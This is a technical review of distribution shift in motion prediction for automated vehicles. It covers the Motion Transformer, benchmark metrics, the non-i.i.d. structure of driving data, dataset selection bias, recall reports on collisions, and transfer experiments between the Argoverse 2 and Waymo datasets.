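# Distribution shift in learned motion prediction for automated vehicles: moving a predictor between simulation and road, between vehicles and between countries

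## What a motion predictor does and how it is scored

Motion prediction means forecasting where other road users will be over the next few seconds, given their recent movement and a map of the road. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it will have moved by the time it reaches them. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Engineers usually test them on more recordings of the same kind, assuming that every example comes independently from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption).

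That assumption fails when a company moves a predictor from a simulator to the road, to a vehicle with other sensors, or to a country with other traffic rules. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it meets in use. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* and concluded that most methods concentrate on one domain and lose significant accuracy outside it. Companies are still making such moves. Digital Journal reported in August 2026 that Waymo would begin mapping streets in Germany within weeks and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel (*US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*).

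### One scene, from sensors to plan

Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting at a junction to turn left. A car is coming the other way at 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h. The car may continue straight, slow down, or turn right into the same street. Whether the automated vehicle should go now depends on which of these the car does.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene several times a second. Detection software finds an oncoming car in each recording and puts a box around it. A tracker links the boxes into a track, the sequence of the car's estimated positions, speeds and headings. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls tracking essential for prediction, because the software needs a vehicle's past states to estimate its speed and its place in the lane. The predictor uses the track to compute several possible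 futures for the car. The planner looks for a path that is safe given those futures, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

This division into modules is still the predominant design, according to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*. They also point out that prediction is hard to separate from planning, because each depends on the other. The oncoming driver, for example, may brake because the automated vehicle creeps forward. Driving tends to be more aggressive when the forecast assumes other drivers will respond to the plan, and more passive when it ignores the plan. Researchers are therefore trying to compute prediction and planning together.

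Wang and colleagues write the prediction task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

Here $o$ stands for the observations from the last $T_h$ seconds, $\hat{s}$ for the road users' states over the next $T_f$ seconds, and $f$ for the predictor. Public benchmarks typically supply 1 to 5 seconds of tracks and require predictions for the next 3 to 8 seconds. Along with the tracks, the predictor usually receives lane centres and boundaries, stop signs, crosswalks and traffic light states.

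The predictor outputs K paths, each with a probability. A single path is not enough because the oncoming car could go straight or turn right, and the average of those two paths crosses the corner of the pavement, where the car will almost certainly not drive.

### How the Motion Transformer computes its paths

The Motion Transformer (MTR) is a good example of how a modern predictor works. Shi, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, and it won that year's Waymo motion prediction challenge. In *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions*, Ullrich, McMaster and Graichen (2024) chose MTR for experiments on moving a predictor between settings, and noted that the top three entries in the 2023 challenge all derived from it.

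MTR first shifts and rotates the coordinates so that the oncoming car is at the origin. It represents the scene as polylines, which are chains of points. Each road user's track is one polyline, with a position, size, heading and speed at every point. For the map, MTR uses the 768 polylines nearest to the car, each covering about 10 metres of lane line, road edge or similar feature. A small network converts every polyline into a list of 256 numbers.

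The lists then pass through six layers of attention, the core operation of a transformer. In each layer, attention updates every list with a weighted mixture of other lists, and training determines how the network sets the weights. MTR restricts the mixture to the 16 nearest polylines, on the assumption that nearby lanes matter more than distant ones. After the last layer, the list for the oncoming car also reflects the lane it is in and the vehicle waiting to turn. A side branch makes one rough forecast for every road user and feeds it back in, so the final paths can account for where the others are heading.

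Decoding starts from a set of goals, which Shi and colleagues chose before training. They collected the endpoints of the recorded paths in the training set, relative to where each road user started, and ran k-means clustering on them. K-means places a chosen number of points so that each lies at the mean of the endpoints closest to it, and these points became the goals. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have a separate set of 64. Many of the vehicle goals lie in a row straight ahead, at the distances that cars reach at different speeds.

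The decoder drafts one path per goal, gathers the 128 map polylines closest to the draft, and revises it, six times over. For each future moment it outputs a bell-shaped spread around each path's position, and a probability $p_k$ for each path. The predicted density at a place $o$ is then

$$P(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} p_k\, N_k(o)$$

where $N_k$ is the spread around path $k$. To get from 64 paths to the six that the benchmark allows, MTR keeps the most probable path, drops others that end within 2.5 metres of it, and repeats.

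Training corrects the position of only the path whose goal lies nearest to the true endpoint, and it raises that path's probability. The source data therefore affect both MTR's network weights and its list of goals, which records where road users in the training recordings ended up. If an engineer retrains the weights on data from a new country but keeps the old goals, the model still relies partly on data from the source country.

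It is harder to say how much this matters. When Shi and colleagues replaced the clustered goals with an even 8 × 8 grid on Waymo's data, the miss rate (the share of cases in which no path comes close enough) rose from 16.7% to 19.7%. So goals that fit the data help, at least on data of the same kind. They also found that the miss rate climbs steeply with fewer goals, because a small set cannot cover all the motions that occur. Badly placed goals would probably have a similar effect. But the decoder can end a path some way from its goal, so the goals bias the forecast without strictly limiting it.

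Later designs rely less on fixed goals. *ControlMTR* (2024) replaces the fixed goals, many of which fall off the road or are otherwise invalid in a given scene, with points along the lanes the car may legally take. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) generates goals for each scene. Both changes make the predictor depend more on the map, which must then describe the permitted lanes correctly in the new setting too.

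Shi and colleagues also trained a new MTR model on a second dataset, Argoverse 2, and took its good result as a sign of "great generalizability and robustness". The result shows that the architecture works on two datasets, but not how a predictor trained on one would perform on the other.

### Four scores and a worked example

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) sets out the scores that Waymo's benchmark uses. For example, suppose the oncoming car actually slows down, and is 10, 18 and 24 metres further on after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. (Real benchmarks compare many more moments, up to ten a second.) The predictor has produced three paths.

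| Predicted path | Probability | Error after 1, 2 and 3 s | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at steady speed | 0.6 | 1.0, 4.0, 9.0 m | 4.7 m | 9.0 m |
| Straight on, slowing | 0.3 | 0.0, 1.0, 1.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Right turn | 0.1 | 0.0, 2.2, 8.1 m | 3.4 m | 8.1 m |

The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the average error of the best path:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - \hat{s}^{\,k}_t \rVert$$

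with $s_t$ the true position at moment $t$ and $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ the position on path $k$. Here it is 0.8 metres. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, looks only at the last moment and comes to 1.5 metres.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path lands close enough to the road user's true position. Waymo's limits differ by direction, since a sideways error may mean the wrong lane while a lengthwise error may only mean the wrong speed. A path may be off by up to 1 metre sideways and 2 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and by up to 3 and 6 metres at 8 seconds. The limits are tighter for slow road users, down to half these values. The slowing path is 1.5 metres off lengthwise, so this case is not a miss, though it would be if the same error were sideways.

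None of these three scores takes the probabilities into account. They look fine in the example even though the predictor gave 60% to a path that ended 9 metres from the truth, and a planner that relied on the most probable path would have used a badly wrong prediction. Mean average precision (mAP) is meant to penalise such errors. To compute it, one sorts the predicted paths from most to least probable and goes down the list. Precision is the share of paths so far that match the truth, recall is the share of road users for whom a match has been found, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, the first path fails and the second matches, so precision is one half when recall reaches one, and the average precision is 0.5. If the slowing path had been given the highest probability, the average precision would have been 1, with minADE, minFDE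 and miss rate unchanged. Waymo computes average precision separately for eight shapes of path, such as straight, left turn and U-turn, and takes the mean, which keeps the many cars driving straight from dominating the score over the few that turn round.

Increasing K, the number of paths allowed, can improve minADE but never worsen it, because minADE counts only the best path. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more paths, while mAP peaked at three paths for the shorter horizons and six for 8 seconds. Scores are comparable only if K, the time horizon and the miss limits are the same. The gap between a predictor's published scores on two datasets may therefore come from different scoring rules rather than from the move between datasets.

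With the rules held fixed, the scores can show what a predictor depends on. Ettinger and colleagues tested an older type of network on vehicles 8 seconds ahead, with six paths:

| Inputs to the network | minADE |
|---|---|
| Tracks only | 2.63 m |
| Tracks and interactions between road users | 1.67 m |
| Tracks and road map | 1.54 m |
| Tracks, road map and traffic lights | 1.52 m |
| Tracks, road map, traffic lights and interactions | 1.34 m |

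Assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity gave an error of 11.0 metres, though this method predicted one path instead of six. Adding the map to the tracks alone reduced the error most, and adding interactions reduced it almost as much. Traffic lights made hardly any difference once the network had the map. A network that relies this much on the map could become much less accurate if the map's content or quality changes.

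These scores are also open loop, meaning that they compare predictions with a recording that the automated vehicle's actions cannot change. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its predictions and the other road users respond. Wang and colleagues warn that a better open-loop score does not necessarily make the whole system drive better.

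### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in research on shift. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 574 hours of traffic from six American cities. Ettinger and colleagues selected the traffic for its interactions and labelled it after the drive, using more accurate software than a vehicle can run in real time. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios, also from six American cities, each with 5 seconds of past motion and 6 of future motion. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about 5.5 hours, from Boston and Singapore. nuPlan has more than 1,200 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and a simulator for testing planners. Shifts, from the Russian company Yandex, has 600,000 scenes from Russia, Israel and the United States, which its designers separated by place and weather so that others could test predictors under shift.

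### Separate predictors in an end-to-end age

Many companies now train their driving software end to end, so one training process adjusts everything between the sensors and the planned path. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). This trend might suggest that separate motion predictors are being phased out.

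In practice, end-to-end and modular designs overlap. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured stages inside. The research system UniAD, for example, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained towards the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar design in a commercial fleet. Training signals run through the whole model, but the model still outputs explicit objects and forecasts of other road users, and a separate layer checks each planned path. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, took this as evidence that Waymo's and Tesla's designs have converged.

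Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that "pure" end-to-end systems, which go from raw sensor data to steering commands with nothing explicit in between, do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has more driverless experience than most companies, but it also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its blog post gives no figures comparing the two designs.

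End-to-end models also face distribution shift, because they learn from recorded driving how people behave in particular places, even if they never output an explicit forecast. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* that working from raw sensor data can avoid errors that a tracker would pass on. However, it also exposes the model directly to a change of camera or lidar. A model that learns to drive by imitation can also create a shift of its own. Guan and colleagues describe how a small departure from human driving leads to situations that are rare in the training data, where further errors compound.

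Engineers can find faults more easily in a system with an explicit forecast than in a pure end-to-end system. If pedestrians in a new city step off the kerb sooner than those in the training data, the end-to-end system shows only a poor plan, and the cause could lie anywhere between the camera and the steering. With an explicit forecast, engineers can drive the new streets with a person at the wheel, record what the pedestrians do, and compute minADE and miss rate before the vehicle acts on any prediction.

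## Why driving data are neither independent nor identically distributed

A predictor's score on held-out recordings indicates how well it will perform in future driving only if the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input scene (tracks and map) and $y$ is what the road user did next. Under the i.i.d. assumption, every example in training, testing and later driving is drawn independently from one fixed distribution $P$.

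What an engineer wants to know is the expected loss of the predictor $f$ on a new draw:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

If the loss $L$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, $R(f)$ is the miss rate in future driving. Nobody can compute it directly, so the engineer averages the loss over $n$ held-out examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that this average is meaningful only if the held-out examples reasonably represent draws from the distribution the model will be used on.

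If the examples are identically distributed, each has expected loss $R(f)$, so their average loss equals $R(f)$ in expectation. If they are also independent, their random errors partly cancel and the margin of error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples halve it. For a miss rate $p$, the 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

The formula gives too narrow a margin for real driving data. If a company tests on 500,000 clips and finds a miss rate of 15%, the formula gives a margin of ±0.1 percentage points, so the company would expect future miss rates between 14.9% and 15.1%.

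### Clips from the same drive

A test vehicle records for hours, and engineers cut the recording into clips of around ten seconds. Clips from the same drive share the weather and time of day, often the road, and sometimes the other drivers. If the predictor does badly in heavy rain, it will do badly on most clips from a rainy drive.

Say the 500,000 clips come from 5,000 drives, with $m = 100$ clips each. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the losses on two clips from the same drive, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the loss on one clip. The total loss over a drive has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms:

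$$\text{Var}(\text{total}) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish, who proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

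With $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7$. The 500,000 clips are then equivalent to about 16,300 independent clips, and the margin on the miss rate is ±0.55 percentage points instead of ±0.1.

| Correlation within a drive | Effective number of clips | 95% margin on a 15% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | ±0.10 points |
| 0.05 | 84,000 | ±0.24 points |
| 0.3 | 16,300 | ±0.55 points |
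| 1 | 5,000 | ±0.99 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which is easy to overlook, more than doubles the margin. Cutting more clips from the same drives hardly helps. With 200 clips per drive instead of 100, the company would have a million clips, but at $\rho = 0.3$ the effective number would rise only from 16,300 to 16,500. Doubling the number of drives would double the effective number of clips.

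In practice $\rho$ is rarely known. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written for tests of language models whose questions come in groups, gives a method that does not need it. For every pair of clips from the same drive, one multiplies the two clips' deviations from the mean score. One then doubles the sum of these products, because the formula counts each pair in both orders, divides by $n^2$ and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. The square root of this total is the corrected standard error. The method still requires the drives to be independent of each other, and drives in the same city with the same fleet are not entirely independent.

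How much the lack of independence matters depends on what the company wants to claim. Baygin and colleagues, who work mainly with medical data, argue that the independent unit must match whatever will be new when the model is used. In their example, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 units if the claim is about new people. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios from only six cities, so for a claim about a seventh city, the relevant sample size is much closer to six than to 250,000.

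Dependence does more damage when it connects the training set to the test set, because the predictor is then tested on scenes very like those it trained on and its score is too good. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) made the dataset in *Argoverse 2* by cutting non-overlapping 11-second windows from 30-second logs and splitting the resulting scenarios at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. One log can supply two windows. If the split treats them separately and one is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The paper also notes that the same junction may appear several times in the data, so a predictor can learn what drivers do at that junction.

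Scenes in Waymo's dataset overlap. Ettinger and colleagues cut 9.1-second scenes from about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds, and Ullrich and colleagues, in their transfer study of MTR, counted 575,205 scenes. That is more than five scenes per segment, but only two fit into 20 seconds without overlapping. Calculating a margin of error from the number of scenes therefore counts many seconds of traffic several times.

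### A different mix of scenes, or different behaviour in the same scene

The other half of the assumption is that the distribution stays the same. A standard way to see what can change is to split it in two:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The distribution $p(x)$ is how often each kind of scene $x$ occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each future $y$ is, given the scene. A covariate shift changes only $p(x)$, while a conditional shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit, which is a covariate shift. They add that pedestrians may also behave differently, which would be a conditional shift.

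Ullrich and colleagues use a slightly finer notation. A domain $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$ consists of the space of possible inputs and how often each input occurs. A task $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f\}$ consists of the space of possible outputs and the function from inputs to outputs that the model has to learn. Since one scene can have several futures, $f$ is best read here as the distribution $p(y \mid x)$. Any of the four parts can change in a move:

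| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{X}$, the possible inputs | The new vehicle does not report traffic light states |
| $P(X)$, the mix of inputs | The new city has more mopeds |
| $\mathcal{Y}$, the possible outputs | The new planner needs 8 seconds of forecast instead of 6 |
| $f$, the link from input to output | The new country has a different rule on turning at a red light |

A mismatch in $\mathcal{X}$ or $\mathcal{Y}$ is usually obvious because it stops the software from running, whereas a change in $P(X)$ or $f$ produces no error message. Ullrich and colleagues converted their simulated tracks and maps into Waymo's format to fix a mismatch of the first kind.

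Here is a made-up example of how each affects the score. A predictor misses 10% of road users in simple scenes and 40% in scenes with turning traffic. In the source city, 80% of scenes are simple, so the overall miss rate is 16%. In the target city, only half are simple, so the miss rate is 25%, even though people behave the same way in both cities. An engineer who knows the target mix can calculate the 25% by reweighting the source scenes. Now suppose drivers in the target city also turn differently, so that the predictor misses 55% of road users in turning scenes. The miss rate rises to 32.5%, and the engineer needs recordings from the target city to find this out, because reweighting source data cannot reveal the change in behaviour.

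Covariate shift is therefore the milder problem in principle, because the relationship the predictor learned still holds. But it can cause serious errors, because a neural network only approximates $p(y \mid x)$, and does so best where it had many training examples. If the source data contain almost no mopeds, the predictor may be badly wrong about them even if mopeds move the same way everywhere.

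In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) connect whether $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same to the direction of cause and effect. If $x$ causes $y$ through a fixed mechanism, such as a law of physics, then $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. In object recognition, $y$ causes $x$, since the pedestrian causes the image. If pedestrians become more common, an ambiguous image is more likely to show one, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes by Bayes' rule.

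Although motion prediction works from the past to the future, the relation between the two can shift because much of what causes a driver's next move is missing from the tracks and the map. Suppose a shopping centre opens down the street to the right of a junction. More of the cars approaching the junction will now turn right, although their tracks and the lanes look the same as before. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues list the prediction of road users among the tasks where causal models have difficulty, because people are part of the process that generates the data.

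The type of shift therefore depends partly on the predictor's inputs. For example, drivers brake earlier in snow. If the input includes the weather, the first winter brings a covariate shift, because snowy scenes are new to the predictor. If the input is only tracks and a map, the first winter brings a conditional shift, because the same input now leads to different futures. Adding the right input can turn a conditional shift into a covariate shift, though the predictor still needs examples of snow to learn from. Many papers use "concept shift" for any conditional shift, while Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues keep the term for changes over time.

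### Datasets made of difficult scenes

Public datasets differ from ordinary driving even before a predictor is moved to a new setting, because their creators select which scenarios to include. Most recorded traffic goes straight at constant speed, so Wilson and colleagues scored every track for its type of road user, its motion, the complexity of the map, the other road users around it and its relation to the recording vehicle, and kept the scenarios with high scores. Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger collection of driving for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and similar events. In the standard validation and test sets, they also favoured road users that did not travel straight or at constant speed.

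Selecting road users for a dataset based partly on what they did afterwards changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well as $p(x)$. Suppose 10 of every 100 cars at a junction turn and 90 go straight, and their earlier tracks contain no information about which will turn. If the selection keeps all 10 turning cars but only 10 of the others, half the cars in the dataset turn. A predictor that learns this dataset perfectly will put the probability of a turn at 50%, when on the road it is 10%. A planner that relies on this prediction will brake for many turns that never happen.

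Selecting scenes this way makes sense because a random sample would contain very few of the situations in which people get hurt. Wilson and colleagues wanted to encourage methods that stay safe in rare events, rather than ones that do well on "easy miles". Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, make a related argument. Standard training gives every example equal weight, but in safety work a risk is its frequency multiplied by its severity, and oversampling severe cases is one way to account for severity. However, the miss rate on such a dataset is no longer an estimate of the miss rate on the road in any city.

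### Roads and road users change

A predictor used in only one city will also face distribution shift eventually. Abrecht and colleagues give examples from perception that also apply to prediction. Seasons change, sensors age, and new kinds of road user appear. Few datasets included electric scooters when these arrived on the streets, and Abrecht and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on data without them would generally label the rider a pedestrian. The predictor would then receive a "pedestrian" moving at the speed of a bicycle.

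Roads also change over time. Wilson and colleagues gave each scenario its own map partly because lanes, crosswalks and ground height can change between two visits to a junction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The vehicles failed to recognise the signs, so this was not a prediction error, but the same kind of change can affect any software that relies on how a ramp looked last week.

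### When the vehicle's own driving causes the shift

The distribution can change for reasons outside the vehicle or because the vehicle itself drives differently. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the second case endogenous distribution shift.

An engineer might record how other road users move around a vehicle whose planner ignores the uncertainty in its predictions, work out how large the prediction errors tend to be, and set the planner to keep at least that much extra distance. The vehicle then drives more cautiously, and the other road users react. On a motorway, for instance, they may cut into the larger gaps. The recordings no longer describe the traffic around the vehicle, so the safety distance may be wrong.

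The data come from a distribution $p_\pi(x, y)$ that depends on the vehicle's driving policy $\pi$. Updating the planner changes $\pi$, which can make an unchanged predictor less accurate on the same streets. Binny and Dixit built on earlier work on "performative prediction", the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Feedback also matters when interpreting the public datasets. Test vehicles recorded Waymo's data and Argoverse 2, so the surrounding traffic was already reacting to how those vehicles drove. A company with a more assertive planner would see somewhat different behaviour from the same drivers, though how different is hard to say. Binny and Dixit's experiments simulated two or three road users, so they show that the effect can occur but not how large it is in real traffic. The later discussion of error bounds covers their method for restoring a guarantee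 under feedback.

### Two collisions with unusual vehicles

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a prediction failure that led to a collision in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. An articulated bus pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The software at first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The bus then slowed down, while the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The vehicle braked too late and hit the back of the bus. The recall covered 300 units of the driving system. Cruise had introduced the responsible part of the software ten weeks before the collision and released a fix two days after it.

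Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with the same pickup in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software on all 444 affected vehicles.

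The second collision also illustrates why errors by different vehicles may not be independent. The Waymo vehicles ran the same software, so if one makes an error in a scene, the next to arrive will probably make it too. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", and if the vehicles made errors independently, two collisions with the same pickup within minutes would be extremely unlikely.

It is unclear from the filings whether these were cases of distribution shift, because both companies entered "not reported" under the cause of the defect. The training data may have contained no such scenes, or a few that made no difference, or the fault may have been in hand-written code. The scenes could also have belonged to the training distribution but been very rare. The i.i.d. assumption would then hold, but it wouldn't help much, since it only supports conclusions about average performance.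 Suppose one clip in a million shows a pickup towed like this. A test set of 25,000 scenarios, the size of Argoverse 2's, has about a 2.5% chance of containing one. If it does, and the predictor fails, the miss rate rises by 0.004 percentage points, about a hundredth of the sampling margin at a miss rate of 15%.

Prediction can also fail in scenes that contain no rare vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which followed a collision in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, involved a situation most drivers see regularly, in which a car edges out of a driveway and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph (about 64 km/h), the Zoox vehicle could make what the company called an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, and plan its own path on that assumption. The predictor needed better probabilities for an ordinary scene, which more examples of strange vehicles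 would probably not have provided.

### Why competition test sets hide the problem

Most published scores come from competitions in which the organisers keep the test answers secret and score each entry on their own server. This stops entrants from training on the answers, but the test still doesn't measure how a predictor copes with something new. As Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) explain in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, the test scenes come from the same sensors, map format, processing software and places as the training scenes, and the organisers selected them by the same criteria. Splitting scenes at random between the training and test sets gives both sets much the same distribution.

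Testing on recorded scenes also hides the other problems in this section. Recorded traffic cannot react, so there is no feedback. Training and test scenes date from the same period, so the roads have not had time to change. A single rare case, such as the towed pickup, has almost no effect on an average over tens of thousands of scenes.

Repeated entries weaken the test further. The first Argoverse forecasting competitions drew more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams, according to Wilson and colleagues. Teams can learn something about the secret scenes from each score they receive, and the best of thousands of scores partly reflects luck. Abrecht and colleagues cite evidence that this need not lead people to choose the wrong model, but the winning score can be unreliable.

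Baygin and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a stricter split that matches the level of the claim. For driving, this would mean holding out whole drives, then whole cities, and checking whether the score falls. A marked fall means that the random split was an easier test. Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, already assigns each city to only one of its splits. But a held-out city in the same dataset shares its sensors, map format and selection rules with the others. Yao and colleagues tested predictors on a different company's dataset. Those trained on Waymo's data did much worse on Argoverse 2 than one would expect from their Waymo scores.

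## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

To measure how much accuracy a predictor loses in a new setting, engineers train it on one dataset and test it on another without further training (zero-shot transfer). The measured loss depends heavily on how they set up the test and what they compare the result with.

### How to run the test

The datasets first need a common format. Yao and colleagues and Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, both converted Argoverse 2 and Waymo's dataset, but made different choices:

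| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Yao and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Prediction horizon | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s | 6 s |
| Lane boundaries | Yes | Not in junctions | No | Yes |
| Road users to predict | 1 per scene | Up to 8 per scene | 1 per scene | All vehicles marked for prediction |

Dropping map information to make two datasets match may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from Bosch's test drives in the Argoverse 2 format, then gave a predictor extra inputs such as speed limits, stop lines and vehicle sizes. Its minFDE over six paths stayed at 0.68 to 0.69 metres whichever inputs they added. However, they tested it on the same kind of data it had trained on, and speed limits might help more when a predictor is moved to faster roads.

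The next step is to train the predictor on each dataset and test it on all of them. Let $e(S \to T)$ be the error of a predictor trained on source $S$ and tested on target $T$. There are two ways to express the loss:

$$\text{change from home} = e(S \to T) - e(S \to S)$$

$$\text{loss on the target} = e(S \to T) - e(T \to T)$$

The change from home compares errors on two different test sets, so it mixes the effect of the move with any difference in difficulty between them. If the target scenes are easier, the error may not rise, even though a predictor trained in the target setting would do much better. The loss on the target avoids this problem because both predictors are tested on the same scenes, but it requires enough target data to train the second predictor.

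Two datasets differ in many ways at once, so the tester should vary one factor at a time, for example by comparing data that the same fleet recorded in two cities. A full report gives the error in metres, the percentage loss and the error of a simple baseline, such as one that assumes constant velocity. If the baseline also does worse on the target dataset, part of the loss probably comes from harder scenes.

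### Argoverse 2 and Waymo in both directions

Yao and colleagues compared three predictors. QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million parameters) represent tracks and lanes as sequences of points. The group's own predictor, EP (345,000 parameters), represents them as polynomials, which are smooth curves with too few coefficients to follow every jitter in a track. One version, EP-Q, learns equally from all road users in a scene, as QCNet does, instead of concentrating on the one that the benchmark scores.

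Since Waymo supplied 472,000 training scenes and Argoverse 2 only 200,000, Yao and colleagues expected predictors trained on Waymo to transfer better. This table gives EP-Q's minADE with a single predicted path:

| Training data | Error on Waymo | Error on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.821 m | 1.464 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.139 m | 1.161 m |

EP-Q's error fell by 0.022 metres when it moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 0.643 metres, or 78%, when it moved the other way. Yao and colleagues concluded that training on Waymo, the larger dataset, had made the predictors less robust.

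That conclusion relies on the change from home. The loss on the target is almost the same in both directions. The EP-Q trained on the other dataset was 0.318 metres worse than the one trained on the target for Waymo's scenes, and 0.303 metres worse for Argoverse 2's. The Waymo scenes were probably easier in this format, since even the EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 did slightly better on them than on Argoverse 2's own scenes.

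The measured loss also depends on which target-trained predictor is used for comparison. QCNet, trained and tested on Argoverse 2, had an error of 0.902 metres, much lower than EP-Q's. EP-Q trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2 was 62% worse than QCNet, while EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo was 39% worse than the best predictor trained on Waymo. Training on Waymo may therefore still be a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the jump from −0.022 to +0.643 suggests.

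Yao and colleagues proposed two explanations for their result. One is that their format made the Waymo task too easy. Waymo selected scenes for their difficult moments, and extending the past motion from 1.1 to 5 seconds may move those moments into the input. To check this, they divided each road user's displacement over 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at its starting speed. A car that continues straight at constant speed scores 1 lengthwise and 0 sideways. The scores were more spread out after 1.1 seconds of history than after 5, so the longer history made the task easier.

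The results from Feng and colleagues also fit this explanation. They used 2 seconds of past motion, and the direction with the larger loss of accuracy reversed. MTR's error rose by 1.50 when it moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2 and by 2.60 when it moved the other way. But they also used a longer prediction horizon and a different score, so the length of the history may not be the only reason for the reversal.

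The other explanation is that Waymo's tracks are less noisy than those of Argoverse 2, and a predictor trained on clean tracks may be less accurate on noisy ones. But Feng and colleagues used the same two datasets and found an effect in the opposite direction, so noise alone cannot explain the result, though it could still contribute. Adding known amounts of noise to Waymo's tracks and repeating the test could show whether it does, but Yao and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

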